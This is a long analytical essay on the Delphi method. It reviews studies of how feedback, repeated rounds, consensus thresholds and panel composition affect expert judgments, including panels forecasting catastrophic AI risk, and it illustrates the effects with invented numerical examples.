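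*The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) tested two changes to the feedback. The first was to tell students only their percentile in the group's distribution, because Dalkey suspected that a median acted as a target. This was no better than the ordinary feedback. The second was to add a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, and accuracy rose significantly. In one series of almanac questions reported by Dalkey and Brown, groups that received a hard fact cut their average error from 1.28 to 0.81, or from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 2.2. Comparison groups with ordinary feedback went from 1.20 to 1.14.

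Supplying a fact therefore cut the error by more than a third, while an ordinary round of feedback cut it by a twentieth. Another round seems to help when panellists learn something new from it. Rowe and Wright make a similar point about one of the tied studies in their count, in which all the panellists started with the same information and so had nothing to learn from one another.

### When extra rounds stop helping

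Brockhoff, in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion* (1975), followed panels for longer than most studies. In 1973 he recruited 32 bank employees in Kiel, Germany, and put them into panels of five, seven, nine and eleven. Over five rounds, they used computer terminals to answer questions about finance, share prices and trade. Half the questions concerned facts about six months old, and half asked for forecasts, mostly up to six months ahead. The table gives each panel's average error as a share of the right answer, so 0.20 means an average error of 20%.

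| Panel | Round one | Round two | Round three | Round four | Round five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, 5 people | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Facts, 7 people | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Facts, 9 people | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Facts, 11 people | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Forecasts, 5 people | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Forecasts, 7 people | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
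| Forecasts, 9 people | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Forecasts, 11 people | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On factual questions, three of the four panels were most accurate in round three and then got worse. Forecast accuracy followed no common pattern. The panel of five ended less accurate than it began, while the panel of seven made its only real gain in round four. None of the differences between rounds was statistically significant. But the spread of answers narrowed between the first and last rounds on at least 80% of the questions in every panel.

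Boredom may explain some of the later decline. The sessions ran for more than three hours, and by the end some members of the largest panel were writing complaints in the space meant for their reasons. Many participants also found it annoying to estimate facts they could have looked up.

Rowe and Wright report that Erffmeyer, Erffmeyer and Lane (1986) found that quality rose until the fourth round and then levelled off. They advise stopping after three rounds, mainly on the basis of this result and Brockhoff's, but admit that the evidence is limited. They also don't know whether the panellists who drop out of longer studies are the worst forecasters or only the busiest.

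### Who has to move

Two studies suggest that rounds help more when panelists know the subject. Rowe and Wright describe a study by Jolson and Rossow (1971) that put almanac questions to separate panels of computing company staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, each panel became more accurate on questions in its own field and less accurate on questions outside it. Riggs (1983) had students predict the winning margins of college football games, and Delphi improved their forecasts more for the game they knew more about.

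Dalkey's data suggest why the group's average can become more accurate. He divided the students on each question into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts had usually been more accurate in round one. When swingers move towards the group's average, the average shifts towards the holdouts, and so towards the truth. In their 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright also found that people with more accurate first answers changed them less.

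An invented example shows how much this matters. Four panellists estimate a quantity whose true value is 50. Two know the subject and answer 40 and 60. The other two, who don't know it, answer 100 and 120. The group average is 80. In the next round, each person who changes their answer moves it halfway towards 80.

| Who moves | Those who know more | Those who know less | Group average | Gap between lowest and highest |
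|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (round one) | 40, 60 | 100, 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Only those who know less | 40, 60 | 90, 100 | 72.5 | 60 |
| Only those who know more | 60, 70 | 100, 120 | 87.5 | 60 |
| Everyone | 60, 70 | 90, 100 | 80 | 40 |

The average improves if only the less informed panelists move their answers toward the group's, and gets worse if only the informed ones do. If everyone moves equally far, the average is exactly as wrong as before, even though the panel reaches its closest agreement. The answers converge in all three cases.

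The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *p* be the share of the panel that knows more, and let *K* and *L* be the average first answers of those who know more and those who know less. Suppose those who know more move a fraction *a* of the way to the group average, and the others a fraction *b*. The group average then changes by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*b* − *a*)(*K* − *L*).

The average moves towards *K* whenever *b* is larger than *a*. The gains are usually modest because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than a quarter. Even if the less informed move halfway and the others don't move at all, the average then shifts by at most an eighth of the distance between the two groups, and by less than a twentieth if only one panellist in ten knows more. The rule assumes that *K* is closer to the truth. If the knowledgeable panellists share a bias, a round that moves the average towards *K* will also move it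 towards that bias.

Ordinary feedback doesn't show panellists whether they are better or worse informed than the rest of the group. Dalkey found that whether people changed their answers, and by how much, depended mainly on their distance from the median. Among people at the same distance from the median, those further from the truth moved somewhat more, which suggests that they had some knowledge they hadn't used, but this effect was much weaker. The procedure therefore improves accuracy when people near the median know more than those far from it. A well-informed person with an unusual answer feels the same pull towards the median as someone who has guessed badly. Dalkey also found that when the group's first answer was already very accurate, any change was likely to make it worse.

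### Five-year forecasts about AI

There is little reason to expect that panelists who know less will change their answers more on a question such as the MIT panel's, about the chance that a given AI risk will cause a catastrophe by 2030, partly because it isn't clear who knows more. Rowe and Wright cite earlier research in which expertise helped people estimate current conditions more than it helped them predict change. Brockhoff ranked the bankers on each of four panels by their accuracy on facts and on forecasts, and the two rankings were negatively correlated in three of the panels. An engineer may know exactly what current AI systems can do and still have no special insight into how a government would respond to an attack that used them.

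The MIT team relied on panellists to say which risks they knew, which makes sense only if people can judge their own expertise. The evidence that they can is poor. In Dalkey's groups, students who rated themselves as more competent were no more accurate than the rest. Brockhoff found that bankers' self-ratings reflected their years in banking and did not identify the best estimators. Rowe and Wright list two studies in which self-ratings seemed to have some value and four in which they had none.

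A facilitator also cannot count on the less informed panellists to be the ones who change their answers. If people hold firm because they are confident, more rounds will help only where the confident panellists are also better informed. One experiment that Rowe and Wright cite found that confident panellists changed their answers less, but their own experiment found no link between confidence and change.

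AI specialists put the chance of catastrophe higher than tournament forecasters, whose estimates are very low. If the forecasters are nearer the truth, the best-informed members of a specialist panel may be the few who answer 1%, and a histogram centred on 15% will pull them upwards. If the specialists are right, the same histogram will correct people who have underrated the danger. The panel would converge in either case, so convergence alone doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. Written reasons, which the MIT team also sent out, offer a better chance of learning, especially where they contain facts that other panellists lacked, such as the current cost of cybercrime. But the team sent the reasons and histograms together, so nobody can tell which changed the answers.

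The form of the question may matter too. According to Rowe and Wright, Parenté and colleagues found that accuracy rose over rounds when panellists predicted when an event would happen, but not when they predicted whether it would. The MIT panel's question is of the second kind. Its horizon is also about ten times longer than those in the forecasting experiments by Dalkey and Brown and by Brockhoff, which were at most about six months.

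Long-range Delphi forecasts have a discouraging record, but it is rarely possible to separate the effect of the rounds from the difficulty of the task. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) followed up with contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 panel provides one long-range AI question whose answers can be compared across rounds. In the last round, its dates for the IQ-test machine became earlier and closer together, so the panel agreed more but was less accurate. The question and the membership had also changed, however, so feedback may not be the cause.

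## Why do panels converge when no answer can be checked?

Dalkey could check his students' growing agreement against the right answers in an almanac. No such check exists yet for a panel's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030, and none will ever exist for a rating of how much a loss of privacy matters. On such questions, the facilitator can report only that the panel agrees more than before. Readers easily take this for progress, although agreement can also rise because panellists drift towards a number for no good reason, dissenters drop out, or the researchers choose an easy definition of consensus.

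### Agreement by arithmetic

Suppose seven invented panellists estimate the chance that some AI risk will cause a catastrophe, and answer 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%. The facilitator tells them that the median is 10%. Each of them then moves part of the way towards it, simply because nobody likes to stand apart. If *m* is the median and *w* is the fraction of the distance that everyone moves, an answer *x* becomes

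*x* + *w*(*m* − *x*).

The gap between any answer and the median shrinks by the fraction *w*, and so does the interquartile range. If *w* is 0.4, the panellist at 60% drops to 40%, the one at 20% drops to 16%, and the one at the median of 10% doesn't move. The interquartile range falls from 35 points to 21, and with the same *w* it would fall to 12.6 after a second round and 7.6 after a third. Dalkey saw similar steady narrowing in most of RAND's exercises, but the formula produces it even if panellists learn nothing.

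The mean also falls, from 20.3% to 16.2%. The panel started with several low answers and a few very high ones, so its mean was well above its median. When everyone moves towards the median, the high answers fall much further than the low ones rise. The table shows that the result changes if panellists move towards a different number.

| Where everyone moves, with *w* = 0.4 | The seven answers (%) | Median | Mean | Interquartile range |
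|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves (round one) | 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 | 10 | 20.3 | 35 |
| Towards the median, 10 | 5.2, 7, 7, 10, 16, 28, 40 | 10 | 16.2 | 21 |
| Towards the mean, 20.3 | 9.3, 11.1, 11.1, 14.1, 20.1, 32.1, 44.1 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21 |
| Towards the most common answer, 5 | 3.2, 5, 5, 8, 14, 26, 38 | 8 | 14.2 | 21 |

All three kinds of drift increase agreement by exactly the same amount. But even though the panel receives no information about AI, a facilitator who shows the median and reports the mean will find that the panel has become less worried, while one who shows the mean and reports the median will find that it has become more worried.

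Estimates of catastrophe are likely to be skewed in this way, because they can't go below zero but can go very high. The MIT team reported averages and sent its panellists histograms, where the most common answer is the easiest to see. If the answers were skewed and panellists moved towards the most common or middle one, the published averages are lower than the ones the panel started with. Without a comparison of the rounds, readers can't tell from the published results whether this happened.

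Dropouts can narrow the spread even faster. If the panellist at 60% leaves after round one and the other six repeat their answers, the interquartile range falls from 35 points to 15 and the mean falls to 13.7%. The range would narrow less if all seven stayed and moved 40% of the way to the median.

A panellist who thinks the others know as much as she does has good reason to treat their answers as evidence and move towards the median. Her new answer looks the same as that of a panellist who moves only to avoid looking odd.

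### 107,585 answers about schizophrenia

Real panellists don't all move by the same fraction, and most don't move at all. In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) tracked individual answers through five Delphi studies they ran with the same design. Each study surveyed a different profession (psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, occupational therapists or social workers). The panellists came from around the world and had at least a year's experience of treating people with schizophrenia. Of the 777 who completed the first round, 628 finished.

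In the first round, panellists answered six open questions about how schizophrenia affects people's lives. The researchers matched the replies to entries in a standard international list of health categories, such as "attention functions". In round two, each panel marked 160 to 184 of these categories as relevant or not to assessing and treating patients. In round three, panellists saw the percentage who had marked each category relevant, along with their own earlier answer, and marked the list again.

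Panelists changed 11.2% of their answers, and half of them changed fewer than 8%. If at least 75% of the panel had marked a category relevant, that share usually rose in round three; otherwise it usually fell. The odds of a rise were 15.3 times as high for categories at or above 75% as for those below. Barrios and colleagues conclude that feedback showing strong agreement increases agreement, while feedback showing weak agreement reduces it.

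The conclusion depends on measuring agreement as the share of the panel answering "relevant". If that share falls from 30% to 20%, the panel has moved closer to unanimity, because 80% now think the category is not relevant, up from 70%. A fall makes the panel more divided only if the share starts above 50% and ends closer to 50% than it began.

Their breakdown of individual answers helps show which of these happened. The table gives the average percentage of each panellist's answers in four groups.

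| What the panellist did in round three | Categories at 75% or more | Categories below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Kept an answer that matched the group's | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Kept an answer that differed from the group's | 6.4% | 39.9% |
| Switched to the group's answer | 5.5% | 13.7% |
| Switched away from the group's answer | 3.7% | 6.2% |

In categories below the 75% mark, twice as many answers switched towards the group's answer as away from it, which looks odd if agreement was falling. The coding seems to explain this. Before anyone switched, only 46.4% of answers to these categories matched the group's (40.2% that stayed the same plus 6.2% that switched away). That figure would have been at least 50% if "the group's answer" had meant the majority's answer. The numbers fit if the team counted "not relevant" as the group's answer whenever a category fell short of 75%. On that reading, "relevant"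 answers to these categories dropped from about 54% to about 46%. A category that changed by exactly this much would be as divided as before, but with a majority for "not relevant".

Panellists had a good reason to drop these categories anyway, because the researchers had asked for the shortest final list that still covered patients' most important needs. A nurse who thought a category marginally useful, and then learned that 40% of her colleagues would leave it out, could sensibly drop it. Barrios and colleagues offer this explanation themselves. It also means that the 75% turning point may depend on the instructions rather than being a natural feature of human judgment. A panel told to leave nothing out might have kept categories with only 60% support.

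The other difficulty is that no group answered again without feedback. Anyone who marks 170 categories twice will change some answers through doubt or carelessness. If opinions stayed the same and all the changes were random, about as many answers would switch towards the group's answer as away from it. For the popular categories, 5.5% switched towards it and 3.7% switched away, so random changes could account for about two-thirds of the moves towards the group. The remaining shift is 1.8 percentage points for these categories and 7.5 points for the less popular ones. The odds ratio of 15.3 makes the effect of feedback look much larger because it counts how many categories rose or fell and ignores by how much.

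### A fake histogram

Giving panellists false feedback is a stronger test of whether they follow it. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, asked a class of 21 people to agree on goals for an imaginary transport scheme. The class suggested 77 objectives, which the researchers grouped into nine goals. Participants then rated the importance of each goal from 1 to 9 in four rounds. Between rounds, they saw a histogram of the group's ratings and the mean.

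For one goal, keeping construction and operating costs low, the researchers replaced the first histogram with a fake with a clearly lower mean. They picked this goal because the class already seemed to agree about it, and they expected the fake to surprise people. Participants received only the fake histogram, with no written comments.

Several participants moved their ratings towards the fake mean. The researchers measured the change in each histogram as the smallest share of the class that would have to change their ratings to produce it. Between the first two rounds, that share was 38% for the cost goal and no more than about 29% for any other goal.

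The next histogram was genuine, and ratings moved back. Scheibe and colleagues describe the third-round distribution as similar to the first, only slightly lower. Their figures suggest that the return was incomplete, since only 14% of the class moved between the second and third rounds, too few to undo the earlier change of 38%. The mean fell from 6.14 in round one to 5.86 in round four, which the researchers attribute to a lasting effect of the fake histogram. This was the only goal whose mean fell, but some other means rose by more than this one fell, without any tampering, so the lasting effect is much less certain than the immediate one.

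The experiment is small, but it shows that people can change their answers in response to a number that contains no information. It doesn't show why. One participant might have believed the histogram and concluded that the others knew something about costs, while another might have wanted to avoid being the odd one out. Both would have returned to their earlier answers after seeing the genuine figures.

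The questionnaire at the end of the exercise gives some reason to suspect the second motive. People who had stayed closest to the most common rating in round three were less satisfied with the process and reported more difficulty exchanging ideas through the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues worried that these participants had only appeared to agree and would later return to their original views. The correlation comes from 21 people and can't show whether conforming made them dissatisfied or whether dissatisfied people didn't bother to argue.

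The researchers also found that the further people were from the most common rating, the more likely they were to move towards it. Some of this movement would happen without group pressure, because someone who has chosen 1 on a scale from 1 to 9 can only move up, and someone who has chosen the most common rating can only move away from it. About 15% of the people already at the most common rating moved, which the researchers took as the normal amount of variation. Counting every move towards the group as evidence of influence could therefore overstate that influence.

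### Movement in both directions

The same caution applies to panels that rate medical and policy questions. Khodyakov and Chen, in *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels*, studied 55 people on two online panels who rated 38 questions, discussed them online and rated them again. They changed 47% of their answers, moving 28% of all answers towards the group median and 19% away from it.

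Panellists therefore moved away from the group on two of every five answers they changed. Discussion may explain some of this, because how much people changed their answers, and in which direction, depended on how actively they took part. The gap between 28% and 19% is also a poor measure of group pressure, because extreme first answers are often partly accidental and a second attempt is likely to land nearer the middle even without feedback. A fall in the overall spread is better evidence, because chance would normally produce new extremes in the second round to replace those from the first.

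How much panellists change their answers also depends on whether they can see their previous ones. In *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies*, Meijering and Tobi (2018) randomly assigned experts in a real Delphi study to receive feedback with or without their own earlier ratings. Those who did not see their earlier ratings changed their answers more often and, apparently, moved further towards the group. However, the study found no difference between the two groups in how much agreement rose.

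One possible reason is that some of the extra changes came from people who had forgotten their first answer, which would not increase agreement. The difference in agreement may also have been too small for one study to detect. Either way, a low rate of change means less in a study that reminds people of their answers. Barrios and colleagues gave their clinicians such a reminder. The MIT team went further and pre-filled the answers, so keeping one took no effort.

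*The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) reports an earlier experiment in which some experts saw both statistics and written reasons and others saw only the reasons. The two groups changed their opinions to the same degree. In one of the questionnaire's two sections, however, agreement fell among the experts who saw only reasons, a result significantly different from the other group's. Reasons seem to move people in several directions, while a statistic gives everyone the same point to move toward. The experiments in the previous section suggest that reasons also improve accuracy more than statistics do, though that evidence is thin.

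More experts dropped out of the group that received statistics as well as reasons. This complicates comparisons of agreement, because a panel looks more united if its dissenters leave. Barrios and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing only people who had answered both rounds, but it remains when researchers report the spread of answers from everyone who responded in each round.

The evidence on which panelists move towards the majority is mixed. Barrios and colleagues cite several studies that found that people who change their answers tend to move towards the majority. One of these, *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, 2011), is also cited as finding no link between changing one's mind and one's professional background. Barrios and colleagues' own results were broadly similar. Age, sex, profession,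 experience and region together explained at most 7% of the differences between clinicians, although social workers switched to the group's answer on the less popular categories about ten percentage points less often than psychiatrists. Other researchers they cite, including Rowe and Wright, found that people with more expertise than the rest of the panel keep their answers.

This disagreement matters a good deal for questions whose answers can't be checked. If better-informed panelists are no more likely than others to keep their original answers, the panel converges on the majority's answer only because more panelists gave it.

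### Consensus by definition

Researchers choose their own threshold for consensus. Barrios and colleagues cite reviews in which it ranged from 50% to 97% agreement, with a median of 75%. Many studies announce no threshold beforehand, and researchers who set one after seeing the answers can more or less choose how much consensus to find.

A 50% threshold, the bottom of that range, is meaningless for yes-or-no questions because at least half the panel must give the same answer. At 97%, two dissenters in a panel of 50 are enough to prevent consensus.

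The length of the rating scale has a similar effect. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 health studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of the panel agreeing. It describes an experiment by Lange and colleagues that compared scales of three, five and nine points, all with a threshold of 75%. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least. The threshold was not equivalent across the scales, because the number of points that counted as agreement differed.

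Whether a panel reaches consensus can depend on the rating scale and on which ratings count as agreement. In an invented panel of 20, five people rate an item's importance as 9 on a nine-point scale, six rate it 8, five rate it 7, and four rate it lower. If ratings from 7 to 9 count as "important", agreement is 80% and the item passes a 75% threshold. The same people, with unchanged opinions, then use a five-point scale. Those who answered 9 choose 5, and those who answered 7 or 8 choose 4. If only a 5 counts as "important", agreement is 25% and the item fails. If a 4 also counts, agreement is 80% again.

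Levels of consensus are hard to compare between the AI panels because Ojanen and colleagues' rule for consensus was much looser than the MIT team's. Neither rule is wrong, but if one panel reached consensus on most items and another on few, the difference mostly reflects the rules.

Panellists may also answer with the consensus threshold in mind. Schifano and Niederberger suggest that some go along with the majority so that the study will end, while others deliberately vote against it. They know of only one publication, by Barrios and colleagues, on how disclosing the level of agreement affects individual answers. If panellists do respond to it, an item at 72% agreement may be especially susceptible when the threshold is 75%. In a panel of a hundred, only three people would need to switch, and those tired of the questionnaire could see that joining the majority might help end the study.

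### Sackman's charge

Sackman argued in *Delphi Critique* (1975) that the method produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He accepted that a panel could reach authentic agreement, but only if its members learned from more information and open argument between opponents. He thought a panel that converged because it had seen a median had merely been given the "correct" answer.

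Sackman's main evidence came from an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif in the 1930s. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. Sherif asked people how far it moved. Their answers were quite different when they were alone but converged on a group norm when they sat in groups of two or three and heard one another's estimates. Sackman pointed out that this took three or four sessions, about as long as a Delphi panel takes to settle.

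Sackman also thought that boredom contributed to convergence. By the third or fourth round, continued disagreement could mean that everyone has to answer the same questions again, and "even die-hards are inclined to yield". Panellists who answer quickly have little reason to defend their answers. When Sackman was a panellist, he timed his answers to a 207-item Bell Canada questionnaire. He took 65 minutes, or 19 seconds an item, and told the director that he had no confidence in the results.

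His other objection was logical, and it applies better to ratings than to forecasts. He argued that adding a median to a question turns it into a different question, so researchers can't compare the answers before and after and call the difference consensus. But a panellist who forecasts the number of data centres in 2032 is forecasting the same number whether or not she sees a median, and later events will settle the forecast in the same way. With ratings, "How important is privacy?" may well become "How important is privacy, given that most people here answered 8?", and no event will show which version she answered.

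Defenders of the method can fairly reply to the comparison with Sherif that panellists may have relevant knowledge. Sherif's participants had none, because the light did not move. Dalkey's students knew a little about their almanac questions, and when their medians changed, they moved closer to the truth about 64% of the time. Suggestion alone would not favour the truth. The clinicians studied by Barrios and colleagues knew a great deal and kept almost nine answers in ten, although many of them already agreed with the majority and had no reason to change their answers.

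But that reply depends on panellists having relevant knowledge, so Sackman's case is strongest where they lack it. Forecasts of AI's effects several years ahead fall between almanac questions, where panellists know something relevant, and the dark-room experiment, where they don't. Panellists know a lot about present systems and much less about how governments, companies and criminals will use the next ones.

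Scheibe and colleagues proposed ending a study when the histogram of answers stops changing, whatever its shape, instead of seeking consensus. A panel could then finish split into two camps. They set the cut-off at a change of 15% of the panel because that was the fluctuation they had measured. The histogram for one of their goals changed by 28.6% between the first two rounds and by 9.5% between the next two, so it counted as stable. By the third round, eight of the nine goals were stable.

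Ending the study when answers stabilize removes the pressure on the facilitator to produce agreement and spares panelists in the minority further rounds. But it can't show whether those who already agree were persuaded or gave in, because their answers would be stable either way. On a panel of 21, a 15% cut-off is only about three people, so chance could easily decide whether the panel meets it.

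Sackman read about 150 Delphi studies and inferred from their methods that most results were probably unreliable. He did not test this experimentally, and admitted he had "suggested, but not proven" it. He also conceded that experiments comparing individuals with groups were inconclusive. He proposed a more adversarial approach in which facilitators would reward outliers and bring controversies into the open.

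### Forecasters who did not converge

Something close to Sackman's alternative has since happened with AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various threats to humanity and explained their reasons to one another. They had four months and incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about AI in the long run, and neither side materially changed the other's mind.

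The organisers then tried again with people recruited for their opposing views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 "AI sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and 11 "AI concerned" people worked together in April and May 2023 on the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In the institute's full report, the concerned group's estimate is 20% and the sceptics' is 0.12%, so the two estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

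The result would have been very different if this group had drifted towards the median as the invented panel did. With 11 people near 20% and 11 near 0.12%, the group's median is about 10%. If the sceptics had moved only 40% of the way towards it, they would have ended at about 4%, more than 30 times their actual figure. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

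In other fields, scholars who work with their opponents also often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked participants in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as either. Many described a more refined version of the theory they had started with.

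Karger and colleagues attribute the stalemate to how far into the future the questions reach. If forecasters were weighing the evidence impartially, four months of good arguments should have brought them closer. But people who don't expect to be embarrassed by a test of their accuracy are free to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Consistent with this, forecasters who were very worried about AI gave particularly extreme estimates for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

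Sackman thought that people follow the group when nothing can prove them wrong, whereas Karger and colleagues think that people then cling to their own views. Both can be right about different people. Sherif's subjects had no opinion about the light beforehand and no reason to care about it. But someone who has spent years worrying about AI, or years arguing that the worry is overblown, has a position to defend and allies who share it.

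The tournaments differ from Delphi studies in other ways that could also explain the result. Participants argued at length, while Delphi panellists see a short summary. In the follow-up, the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the group lacked moderates who might have drifted together. The main comparison is also between two camps. Members of each camp may have grown more alike even though the camps stayed apart, and a facilitator who looked only at the spread within one camp would then report convergence.

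The evidence so far suggests that on questions about AI, panelists without firm views drift together while those with firm views stay where they are. The interquartile range, the usual measure of a Delphi panel's agreement, would hide this because it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. In a panel of eleven, two people could insist on a 60% chance of catastrophe in every round while the other nine converged on 5%. The interquartile range would fall to zero, but those two would still account for about 11 of the 15 percentage points in the panel's mean.

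## Does it matter who is on the panel and whose answers they see?

Recruitment determines which experiences can affect a panel's answers, and the form of the feedback determines whether panellists can see that a disagreement is between groups. For example, two panellists who keep disagreeing with the other nine may be stubborn, or they may be the only ones an automated system has refused a loan. The other nine could not learn which from a median. Health researchers have tested the point about feedback in randomised trials. The evidence on AI panels is thinner and mostly concerns who took part and how many finished.

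### Patients and surgeons

Health researchers often use Delphi studies to draw up a core outcome set, a short list of results that every trial for a given condition should measure. Patients and clinicians rate the candidate outcomes, and they often disagree. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, built an experiment into three Delphi studies. Panels in two of them chose outcomes for trials of bowel cancer surgery and breast reconstruction, and the panel in the third chose what surgeons should tell patients before surgery for oesophageal cancer.

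About 420 patients and 250 health professionals, most of them consultant surgeons, completed both rounds. They rated the importance of each item from 1 to 9. Before round two, a computer assigned them at random to one of two kinds of feedback. Half saw their own earlier ratings and a summary of the ratings from their own group, either patients or professionals. The other half saw a separate summary for each group. A group kept an item if at least 70% of its members rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it 1 to 3.

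The kind of feedback made almost no difference to how many ratings people changed (about half in most groups) or how far they moved them, but it did affect which items were kept. In the table, "agreement" is the share of items that patients and professionals either both kept or both dropped.

| Study | Items in both groups' top ten, round one | Agreement, own group's scores only | Agreement, both groups' scores | Items kept under one kind of feedback only |
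|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 5 | 65% | 74% | 22% (patients), 4% (professionals) |
| Breast reconstruction | 9 | 82% | 94% | 3% (patients), 9% (professionals) |
| Oesophageal cancer | 4 | 65% | 78% | 5% (patients), 19% (professionals) |

Patients and professionals agreed more when they saw each other's scores, but mainly about what to leave out. In the bowel cancer study, both groups kept ten items under either kind of feedback, but the number both dropped rose from 20 to 24 when they saw each other's scores. In the breast study, the groups agreed on four more items, three of which both dropped.

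The oesophageal figures are not a fair comparison. People who saw only their own group's scores received only the items their group had kept in round one, so Brookes and colleagues could compare patients and professionals on just 29 items. People who saw both groups' scores rated 51. On the 29 items that everyone rated, the average gap between patients and professionals on the nine-point scale was 0.23 points among people who saw both groups' scores and 0.40 among those who saw only their own group's, a real but small difference.

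Random assignment makes these trials stronger evidence than a comparison of one round with the next. Everyone had the same time to think and saw their own earlier ratings, so differences between the two halves must come from the feedback or from chance.

Chance could explain much of the 3% to 22% of items that only one half of a panel kept. If exactly 70% of all patients think an item essential, then about half the time, one random group of 40 patients will reach a 70% cutoff and another will miss it, even if both see identical feedback. Brookes and colleagues found that the halves differed by less than five percentage points on roughly a third of these items. They did not compare two groups given the same feedback, which would have shown how many items differ by chance alone.

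The effect of seeing professionals' scores was also puzzlingly inconsistent across items. Patients at first rated passing blood after bowel surgery higher than professionals did, with averages of 7 and 5. In round two, 79% of patients who saw only patients' scores called it essential, against 55% of those who also saw the professionals' scores, so the second group seems to have followed the professionals. But professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, and patients who saw this were less likely to call it essential than those who didn't (56% against 74%).

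### Vicarious thinking

The trials cannot show why people changed their ratings. In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) invited participants who changed a rating to explain why in their own words. They sorted 2,298 reasons from three core outcome studies, on anal, stomach and prostate cancer, into themes. The most common was having had time to reflect (23%), followed by vicarious thinking (21%), which means judging an outcome's importance from someone else's position. In all three studies, vicarious thinking made up about three times as large a share of professionals' reasons as of patients'.

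A surgeon who raises a rating after seeing the patients' scores can be learning from relevant evidence. How much an after-effect matters depends partly on what it is like to live with, and patients know that better than surgeons do.

The reverse case is harder to judge because the new rating doesn't show why a patient changed her mind. If she lowers her rating of passing blood, she may have inferred that surgeons know it is less serious than it looks, or she may have assumed that doctors know best about something she has experienced and they haven't.

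The reasons participants wrote down suggest little deference to doctors. Of the 425 vicarious reasons, 103 cited patients' scores and only 16 cited professionals' scores. Patients cited professionals' scores just four times. But in 145 reasons, participants cited other people's scores without saying whose. Nothing in those reasons shows that they had imagined anyone's situation, and some may simply have gone along with the group. Another 79 reasons came from meeting or hearing from patients, which could have happened without any feedback.

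People also don't always know why they changed their minds, and some give the reason they think researchers want to hear, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge. Between 29% and 65% of those eligible gave any reason. Everyone in the analysis saw the groups' scores separately, so the analysis can't show whether another kind of feedback would have prompted less vicarious thinking.

### What a pooled average hides

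Brookes and colleagues note that most Delphi studies with mixed panels send out one average for everybody. That average depends on how many people of each kind the facilitator recruited. Suppose a panel of 40 rates the AI impact "people cannot appeal when an automated system refuses them benefits" from 1 to 9 for importance. For simplicity, all the developers answer 3, all the researchers and officials 5, and all the people who have been through such a refusal 9.

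| Invented panel | Developers (3) | Researchers (5) | Officials (5) | Affected people (9) | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly specialists | 14 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Equal groups | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Half affected people | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 6.8 |

Nobody's opinion differs from one row to the next, yet the impact looks minor on the first panel and fairly important on the third.

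On the first panel, the median is 5 and the quartiles are 3 and 5. All three figures would be the same if the four affected people had answered 5 like the officials, so feedback in this form doesn't reflect their concern. The average, 4.7, does reflect it, but if everyone moves 40% of the way towards that average, the affected people drop from 9 to 7.3, while the developers rise only from 3 to 3.7.

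A histogram would show four answers at 9 but not who gave them. The other panellists might assume that those four people were extremists or had misread the scale. Separate group averages of 3, 5, 5 and 9 would show that the groups disagree, and panellists could then ask what the affected people know.

Only a few experiments have tested pooled feedback. Campbell, Hann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings*, randomly assigned doctors and health care managers to see either their own group's ratings or the whole panel's. The two kinds of feedback led to different lists of valid measures of primary care quality.

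MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, compared three kinds of feedback in the prostate cancer study that Fish and colleagues later drew on. Some participants saw the scores of their own group (patients or professionals), some saw both groups' scores separately, and some saw one combined distribution. At the end, patients and professionals agreed on 92%, 90% and 84% of outcomes respectively (the text also gives 87% for the last figure). In round one, before anyone had seen feedback, the three sets of participants agreed on 91%, 90% and 84%.

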